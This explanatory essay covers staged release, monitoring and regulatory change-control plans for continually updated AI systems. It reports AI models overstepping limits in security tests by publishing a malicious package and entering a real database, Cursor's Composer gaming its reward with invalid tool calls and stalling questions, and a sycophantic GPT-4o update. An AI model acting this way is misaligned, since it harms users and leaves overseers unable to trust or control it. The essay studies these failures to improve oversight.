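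Some people object that AI differs too much from other software, and that rules borrowed from cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves AI. This reply answers the objection for fraud, where the attacker is outside the system. It is less convincing for harm that nobody intended, such as an assistant that slowly learns to flatter customers, because there is no adversary to imitate. The shop can use the cybersecurity approach for its exercises and leave the wider questions to a separate review.

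### When tests do harm

Organisational failures also caused damage during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the test environment. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database.

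Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that judgement in September after finding a fourth case. Its investigators concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. Tests before release had not predicted this behaviour.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed a separate incident that occurred during a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

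In the same post, Anthropic sets out rules for outside testers who run cybersecurity tests on models without the usual safeguards. They must check before every test that the environment is sealed, and confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another one. The instructions must phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. A monitor watches the model's actions and ends the run if the model leaves the agreed scope.

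A red team testing the shop's assistant could also do harm without reaching any outside system. If the test conversations get into the live records by mistake, the assistant will learn from them in tonight's rewrite, and this will affect real customers tomorrow. To check for this, the team can mention an invented product in every test conversation, and the shop can search the live records and notes for that name before the next rewrite.

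## Releasing updates in stages and watching them in use

Simulations, replays and red-team exercises can all take place before a customer sees the new notes. Once the shop starts to use them, it can still limit the harm by giving them to a few customers first and keeping the old notes ready. A cautious release has seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The new notes face test cases, with no customers involved | Faults that the test cases cover |
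| Shadow mode | The new notes run on live messages, but customers see only the old assistant's replies | Crashes, slow replies and unusual refund attempts |
| Canary release | A small share of customers, such as 5%, get the new notes | Common failures, including those that depend on customers' reactions |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which customers get which notes | Whether the new notes caused a change in ratings, refunds or complaints |
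| Full release | Everybody gets the new notes | Rarer failures, and effects of scale such as customers sharing a trick |
| Monitoring | The shop keeps measuring | Later changes in the customers or the assistant |
| Return to a snapshot | The shop restores the old notes | Whether the problem goes away with the new ones |

The stages can overlap. A canary release is also a randomised comparison if the people in it are chosen at random. A shop that rewrites its notes every night has only a day for the whole sequence, so it must shorten some stages or release less often.

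The gate doesn't have to pass or fail an update when the evidence is weak. In Bhardwaj's method for testing agents, a result can be "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", which means the tester needs more runs. Stopping as soon as the evidence was strong enough reduced the number of runs by 78% in his experiments.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode avoids one weakness of replay because the new version works with today's messages, orders and stock levels instead of old ones. The shop sends a copy of each message to a second assistant that uses the new notes. This assistant can look up an order, but other software blocks and records any refund it tries to make. If the old assistant makes 400 refunds in a day and the new one attempts 900, the shop has found a likely problem without paying the extra refunds.

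Shadow mode can't show how customers would respond to the new assistant, because they never see its replies. As in replay, the comparison is therefore fair for only one reply at a time, and the rewriting program gets no ratings of the new replies to learn from.

Cursor had this problem with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is

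$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion is worthwhile only if the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Shadow mode could record what a new model would suggest, but users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see. Cursor therefore released each new version to users and collected their responses for the next training step. Each cycle of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

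### Canary releases and randomised comparisons

If the new notes lead to a wrongful refund in 1% of conversations, a 5% canary limits the first day's wrongful refunds to about five instead of 100. The shop should choose the canary group at random. If it picked customers who write at night, for example, a rise in complaints might come from those customers and not from the notes. It should also assign versions by customer rather than by conversation, so that someone who writes twice gets the same version both times.

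*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix tests new versions of its app this way. One random group gets the new version and another gets a copy of the existing one. The test compares the full range of results in each group, because an average can hide a serious fault. For instance, the average wait for a video to start might stay the same while a few viewers wait much longer than before.

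The test detected longer waits after 65 seconds in one canary and a drop in video starts after 11 seconds in another. Netflix's previous method would have needed at least 30 minutes. Detecting a fault this quickly requires many events per second and a fault that shows up immediately. The shop's canary has only 500 conversations a day, and a customer may not find out until the following week that a promised refund never arrived.

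Learning makes a live comparison harder. If the rewriting program reads conversations from both groups, anything it learns from the canary customers can enter the other group's notes the next morning. If each group has its own program, the canary's program learns from 500 conversations and the other from 9,500, which could itself cause a difference. To compare two sets of notes, the shop should freeze both until the comparison ends. To compare two update rules, it should give each one a separate random group of the same size and let both learn.

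### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the Tab approach to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues describe the cycle in the company's account of March 2026:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' work with the current version.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
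4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to check for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

The whole process takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version that Cursor is improving. Using older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it is useful.

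In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits in their code and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model's response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how certain the two smaller changes are.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. One involved the tool calls it often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

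The second exploit was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often sensible, but nothing in the reward kept them from becoming more frequent, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

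Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's cheating is less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulated test, because real users are trying to get work done. This argument is good for exploits that annoy people but weaker for the clarifying questions, since each one could have seemed reasonable to the user who received it. Cursor saw the problem only when it looked at the overall editing rate.

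The tests run before each release can't cover everything either. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that communication style and how much effort the model puts into a task are "not well captured by existing benchmarks". With several releases a day, declines too small for the tests to detect could accumulate quickly.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a harmful change can pass every stage before full release. Unlike Composer's frequent updates, this was a single release that people had discussed and approved. OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

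OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released the update. Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In the live comparison, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

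The problem was clear after two days of monitoring. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

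The live comparison also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the behaviour that the training had encouraged was likely to pass the test. Cursor caught Composer's second exploit because it was tracking a number that got worse as the exploit spread. If the shop's rewriting program learns from ratings, its live comparison should include measures that a pleasant but useless reply can't improve, such as how many customers write again about the same problem within a week.

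OpenAI said it would block future releases over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the live comparison looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Blocking releases on qualitative evidence addresses the failure most directly, because the testers' unease was the only evidence before release that suggested a problem. This is difficult to do with a system that changes every night, because expert testers need time to form an impression.

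### How rare a failure a release can reveal

A stage can reveal only the failures that happen during it. By the formula used earlier for simulated runs, a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 50,000 conversations requires about 150,000 conversations. That is 15 days of the shop's full traffic, or 300 days of a 5% canary. Somebody also has to notice the failure. If employees read a random 1% of all conversations, they would need about 1,500 days to have the same chance of seeing one.

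By then, the shop would be testing a different assistant. The notes change every day, whether the test takes 15 days or 300, so each version handles only a small part of the 150,000 conversations. The table shows the chance that a failure appears at least once during the one day a version is in use.

| How often the failure occurs | One day of a 5% canary | One day of full traffic |
|---|---|---|
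| Once in 100 conversations | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 1,000 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 50,000 | 1% | 18% |

A one-day canary is therefore good at catching common failures but will miss most rare ones. Keeping the notes fixed for longer would catch more of the rare ones, but the assistant would learn more slowly. The shop can also look for rare failures where they are most likely, for instance by having an employee check every refund over £100. To prevent failures that would be unacceptable even once, it needs a firm limit, such as an order system that blocks refunds above the purchase price.

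### Why daily checks raise false alarms

Suppose the shop compares complaints in the canary group with those in the old group, and raises an alarm if a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If the notes are equally good, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. But if the shop repeats the test every morning and stops at the first alarm, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and with enough tests one becomes almost certain.

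Lindon and colleagues measured this effect by generating 100 pairs of data streams with no real difference between them. They tested each pair after every new observation, up to 5,000 per stream. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 pairs, while a test designed for continuous checking raised none.

Repeatedly checking the results of a live comparison can produce false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,089 live comparisons by customers of the software company Adobe. With repeated checking, an ordinary test found a significant difference in 901 of them, but a test that corrects for repeated checking confirmed only 593 of those. Some of the other 308 may have been real differences that the stricter test missed, but many were probably false alarms.

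### Tests that allow constant checking

An anytime-valid test keeps its limit on false alarms no matter how often the tester looks at the results or why they decide to stop. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) applied this idea to live comparisons of websites. The usual explanation is a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that all is well, at odds that give no profit on average if the claim is true. Let $E_t$ be the gambler's money after $t$ observations. If the average of $E_t$ is at most 1 under the claim, whatever rule decides when to stop, statisticians call it an e-process. It then satisfies Ville's inequality:

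$$\Pr\left(E_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20 if the claim is true. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at £20 would end up with more than £1 on average, which the fair odds rule out. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that a researcher can therefore reject the claim the first time the gambler reaches £20, however often the researcher has checked before.

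Suppose the shop claims that at most 1% of conversations lead to an unrequested refund, and the gambler bets that the rate is 2%. Each such refund multiplies the gambler's money by $0.02/0.01 = 2$. Each conversation without one multiplies it by $0.98/0.99 \approx 0.99$. If the true rate is 2%, the money typically reaches £20 after about 770 conversations, or a day and a half of the canary. The shop can check the total after every conversation.

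This bet also remains valid when the notes change every night, because it requires only that each conversation, whichever notes are in use, has at most a 1% chance of an unrequested refund given everything that has happened so far. But the gambler loses money while all is well. After ten good days at full traffic, the gambler has almost nothing left, and if the rate then jumped to 2%, it would take another eight days for the money to reach £20.

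The shop can fix this by dividing the original £1 into 90 equal stakes and starting a new bet with each night's notes. A bet that starts on the night of the jump has to grow 1,800-fold instead of 20-fold, but this takes only about 1,900 conversations, or roughly five hours of full traffic. The 5% limit then covers all 90 nights together. If the shop ran a separate test with its own 5% limit for each of 90 harmless updates, it could expect up to 4.5 false alarms.

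This protection requires more observations. Maharaj and colleagues found that their anytime-valid test needed two to three times as many as an ordinary test with exactly the right sample size to have the same chance of detecting a real difference. But testers need to know how large the difference will be to choose that sample size, and they rarely do. The anytime-valid test can stop early if the difference is large and continue if it is small.

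### Audits with a few well-chosen cases

Testers often examine only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one after seeing the earlier results. An ordinary test isn't valid here, because neither the cases nor their number is fixed in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this with the same kind of bet. The claim under test is that the system is accurate at least a fraction $q$ of the time in every sufficiently large group of cases. The auditor picks a group that might be weak, draws a case from it, and updates

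$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{p(Y_k;\, q-\delta)}{p(Y_k;\, q)}$$

Here $Y_k$ is 1 if the answer to case $k$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $p(Y_k; \gamma)$ is the probability of that result for a system with accuracy $\gamma$. The auditor bets that the accuracy is $\delta$ below the standard. With $q = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.2$, each wrong answer triples the money and each correct one multiplies it by 0.78. Six wrong answers in 20 cases bring the total to about £21.60, which is enough to reject the claim.

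To pass a system, the auditor must make a second bet, against their own claim to have a strategy that will find a weak group within a chosen number of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably reject this claim before the auditor has checked that many cases, so an audit can end early only if the system fails.

The method was tried on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer cases than auditors that followed a fixed plan. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the location of the fault could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

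Auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a weak group, so a pass, like a red team finding nothing, is convincing only to the extent that the search was thorough. The method also assumes that the system answers the same way throughout the audit, so the shop should run the audit on a snapshot rather than the live assistant.

### When the judge changes instead

An alarm doesn't show what caused it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can begin in users' requests, the model, its tools, its sources of information or users' feedback. The monitor can also change. If the shop uses a language model to score conversations and the supplier updates that model, scores may fall even though the assistant is as good as before, and the shop might then withdraw a version that works well.

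*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of old conversations that people have scored. The current judge scores them again at regular intervals, and a second e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Changes in the assistant can't affect these old conversations, so if the gap shifts, the judge must have changed. If this second test raises an alarm before the main one or soon after it, the verdict is that the judge has drifted.

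In Li's experiments, this test detected a change in the judge's version in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the monitored system. When a stricter scoring prompt distorted the main monitor, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, an ordinary test repeated on recent scores, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method can't separate the two causes if the judge and the assistant change at about the same time, so after a "judge" verdict the shop should rescore the recent conversations with a judge it trusts.

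Human scores are more reliable than automatic ones but cost more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human scores with many automatic ones. In one test, the model's true error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 for an alternative method. Even a valid monitor with few false alarms can therefore be slow to detect a fault.

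### Drift limits that trigger a new test

Monitoring waits for bad results, whereas a drift limit of the kind described earlier can trigger a full test sooner. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turn such a limit into an anytime-valid test. They give the same prompts to the old and the current model and score each reply between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. The claim under test is that the distance between the two sets of scores is at most $\varepsilon$. After each prompt, the gambler's money becomes

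$$E_t = E_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the old and current models' scores, and $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the two models. Dividing by $e^{\varepsilon}$ makes the bet unprofitable, on average, as long as the drift stays within the limit.

Richter and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ by measuring how much a model's scores changed when they varied only the settings that control its random choice of words. They then trained five versions of a Llama 3 model on tasks unrelated to toxicity. With this strict limit, the test detected the change in all five, usually within hundreds of prompts. One version had become more toxic than a model that others had deliberately trained to refuse less.

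The shop could set its limit in a similar way. Suppose that running the 500 questions in its probe set twice with the same notes changes the outcome on 2% of them by chance. A limit of 1% would then trigger a full test almost every night, while 5% would leave room for ordinary variation. As before, the shop would measure the distance from the last fully tested notes. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh inputs that differ from the usual ones, since a fixed set can't represent new kinds of request.

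An overall limit can miss a small change with serious effects. If the new notes lead the system to approve every refund for one kettle, the outcome might change on only two of the 500 questions. Richter and colleagues likewise warn that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as a hidden trigger. The shop can add a separate limit of zero for certain outcomes, such as approving a refund for an order that doesn't exist. It can also repeat the full test after a fixed number of days, even if no limit has been crossed.

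When the assistant crosses a limit, the shop should pause the rewriting program and go back to the last tested notes until the new ones pass. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a system learned from use. With such a log, the shop could find the night the behaviour changed and the conversations that led to it.

### Returning to an earlier snapshot

Restoring a snapshot is usually easier than repairing the current state, though it also discards useful learning. But it takes time (OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours), and the old version may no longer work with tools that have changed since.

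Restoring the snapshot resets only what the shop saved in it. If the bad notes were in use for three days and caused wrongful £40 refunds in 1% of conversations, the shop has already paid £12,000. Customers still have emails promising refunds, and an accounting program may have copied the false orders into its own records. Similarly, restoring old Composer weights wouldn't remove faulty code that users had already accepted into their projects.

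Some of these leftovers can influence the restored system. OpenAI saw that ChatGPT's stored memories of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general. An older model could pick up some of that behaviour by reading memories written during the bad period. The shop's rewriting program could also relearn the bad rule from the records of those three days, as it could after a red-team attack.

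The shop can prepare for this by labelling every conversation, refund, email and stored record with the version of the notes that produced it. When it has to return to an earlier version, it first stops the rewriting program, then restores the old notes and sets aside all records with the bad version's label. Employees can use the same labels to find the affected customers and correct what the assistant told them. The shop should practise the whole procedure on a copy of its systems and time how long it takes until every customer is talking to the old assistant again.

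## Rules for approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device usually needs a regulator's permission to sell it, and must get permission again for any later change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This suits a device that changes every few years, but software that retrains every month could change again before the regulator had finished reviewing the previous change.

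A regulator can instead approve the method of changing the product. The manufacturer states in advance which changes it may make and which tests they must pass. If $c_t$ is a candidate update, $M$ is the set of changes in the plan and $G$ is the agreed gate, the version in use follows the rule

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c_t & \text{if } c_t \in M \text{ and } G(c_t) = \text{pass} \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

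The regulator reviews $M$ and $G$ once, and the manufacturer then applies the rule without asking again.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed this approach for machine-learning devices in 2019, and a law of December 2022 gave it the power to approve such plans. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, explains what the plans should contain. The FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts. Officials stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. Manufacturers can still apply separately for each change.

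The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a group of patients within the approved population.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and evaluate the model, and release the update. It sets out the methods and acceptance criteria for each planned change. It also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about an update and monitor the device afterwards. The guidance suggests considering when to return to an earlier version.

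The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the original device with a version containing each change alone, then considers how the changes interact and their combined effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why combined effects need to be assessed. Each of its changes had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI withdrew the update.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

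A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The guidance illustrates the boundary with invented devices, including these four:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity close to the original's | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
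| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube software | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The plan lists the change to the ventilator software, but the software still falls outside the plan because the manufacturer didn't follow the agreed method. Departing from a plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

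The manufacturer retrained the intensive-care monitor's model to improve its sensitivity and found that it had accidentally gained the ability to predict trouble before it began. A company can wait to advertise such an ability until the regulator has reviewed it. Keeping the ability out of use until then is much harder with an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language, because users may discover it themselves.

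### Automatic and site-specific updates

Manufacturers must state in the plan whether people or software will deploy each change. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, even continuous ones, but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go, and recommends discussing the updates with the agency before submitting an application.

In the plan, the manufacturer must also state whether every device will get the same update. If a hospital's version will adapt to its own patients, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify a change. The labelling must describe the version each user has, including site-specific changes. A system that updates every night at 200 hospitals could therefore need 200 new descriptions a day.

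Testing is also harder, because a hospital that sees 30 patients a year with a certain condition can't supply enough cases for a precise test of its own version. A manufacturer could pool cases from several hospitals, but the result might then hide a version that works badly at one of them.

### Test data and acceptance criteria

The FDA expects manufacturers to keep test data separate from the data used to develop the model. The test cases should represent the patients who will use the device and should generally come from different sites than the training data. Manufacturers who plan to reuse a test set should explain how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it.

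The plan sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original and the last modified version. This limits bio-creep, the gradual decline described earlier, but a device that has improved a lot could still lose those gains in small steps.

If a version's failure is final, the manufacturer records it and keeps the version out of use. The manufacturer can repeat the test if an investigation finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. Repeating it is reasonable after a problem such as a corrupted data file, but every repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

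### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under a plan. Some of its authors work for Imvaria.

Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can breathe out after a deep breath). If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1.

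The new version had to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The company also had to show that it was less than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, while version 1 detected 34 and correctly cleared 188. Version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so the update passed easily.

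These results don't establish that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was correct on eight of them. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00, but that fits a test of whether the versions flagged different numbers of patients (both flagged 63), not whether one was correct more often.

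The ten-point margin is also wide for a system with a sensitivity of 41%. If the test were large enough, a version that detected 32% of patients with the disease could pass, even though it would miss more than a fifth of the patients that version 1 detects. Among patients whose breathing capacity was above 75% of the expected value, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases. This weakness didn't prevent the update's release because the plan only required the update to be not much worse than the original.

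The company tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1. None were in the training data, but the company already knew how the first version had performed on them. Reusing the patients once probably reveals little, but the risk would grow if the company tested every later version on them. Their scans also date from 2005 to 2018. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* had warned that the original results might not apply to newer equipment, and testing version 2 on the same scans doesn't show whether they do.

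The sources disagree about when the FDA approved the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say it was part of the device's original authorisation, which they date to 2024. The FDA's database (FDA, 2025) lists a version of Fibresolve "with PCCP" (a predetermined change control plan) that the agency cleared on 7 November 2025. The date matters because acceptance criteria are convincing only if the company fixed them before seeing the results.

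### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) studied 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 and found plans for only 43 of them (5.4%), according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Some manufacturers without plans may not have intended to change their devices, and the FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024.

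Public information about the plans was also incomplete. The researchers looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an arrangement for notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four for 72% of the plans, and a list of changes for 90%. For the other 10%, a hospital can't tell even roughly from public information how its device may change.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

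The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change, but for systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation required by Annex IV.

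The Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. A provider could write "the model will retrain on new data" or give a protocol as long as an FDA plan, and it is unclear how much detail would be enough. "Substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules, so a manufacturer may have to assess the same update under two different tests.

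The EU also addresses a risk that the FDA's comparison of versions can miss. If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15(4) requires its provider to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The shop's refunds created this kind of feedback loop, and comparing two sets of notes on a fixed set of old conversations wouldn't reveal it. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. A July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, lets them do this without following a European Commission template, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

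None of these high-risk rules apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Systems | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Those listed in Annex III, such as systems for recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 111(2), the rules generally apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether a year of small automatic updates would add up to a significant change.

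The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, since Annex III doesn't list customer service. But if it began deciding which customers could buy on credit, it could fall into a listed category even if no one had released a new product. The shop should therefore check each update for new uses as well as errors.

A proposed reform of the EU's medical device rules would add plans like the FDA's. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell devices that don't adapt. The paper's objection to the plans is that they cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee, and foreseeing changes is often impossible for the most innovative devices.

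### Could a plan cover a general-purpose agent?

Advance approval has advantages when a system does one measurable job. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, argues that without good plans, repeated reviews could delay improvements that would help patients. A plan also makes a company commit to its tests before it knows which version will pass them. No regulator could review every update separately for a system that changes every night, although doing so would be more thorough.

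The main argument against advance approval is that the company runs and judges its own tests, and the regulator doesn't see the results before release. A plan can also go out of date as patients and equipment change. Independent test data and regular inspections would reduce both problems without requiring a new application for each update.

A harder problem is that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might learn. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises that an FDA plan isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning or new uses. An agent that writes its own tools may learn autonomously and take on new uses within hours.

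A plan could set limits instead of listing changes, much as the FDA suggests for automatic updates. The shop's plan might let the rewriting program adjust when the assistant offers each of its five remedies, but not add a tool or raise the refund limit. Each night's notes would have to pass a test on new conversations and stay close to the last fully tested version. Anything else would need separate approval. This could work because the assistant has a narrow job and the shop can measure most of the important outcomes.

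For a general-purpose agent, the tests alone would be a large undertaking. Suppose a plan covered 1,000 kinds of task and required each success rate to be accurate to within five points, with 95% confidence for all of them together. By the formula used earlier for simulations, each kind of task would need

$$n = \frac{\ln(2 \times 1{,}000 / 0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 2{,}120$$

test cases, or about 2.1 million for every update. The plan would still provide no evidence about the tasks it left out.

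Limits on permissions are easier to check. A regulator could approve an agent that may learn freely but can't spend money, send messages or install software without a person's consent. This would prevent some serious harms whatever the agent learned, but not bad advice, which requires no special permission.

The GPT-4o update shows this gap. It gave the model no new tools, and it would have been approved under a plan based on OpenAI's release tests at the time. A plan for such a system should therefore let people stop an update even if it meets every written criterion, as OpenAI later promised to do.

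Even then, a regulator shouldn't approve an unlimited series of updates to a general-purpose agent. It could approve a fixed number, such as ten, and require independent testers to examine the current version before approving more. The testers could look for abilities and failures that the plan didn't mention and add them to the criteria for the next ten updates. An agent that updates every night would need an outside test every ten days, so its developer would probably have to release updates less often.
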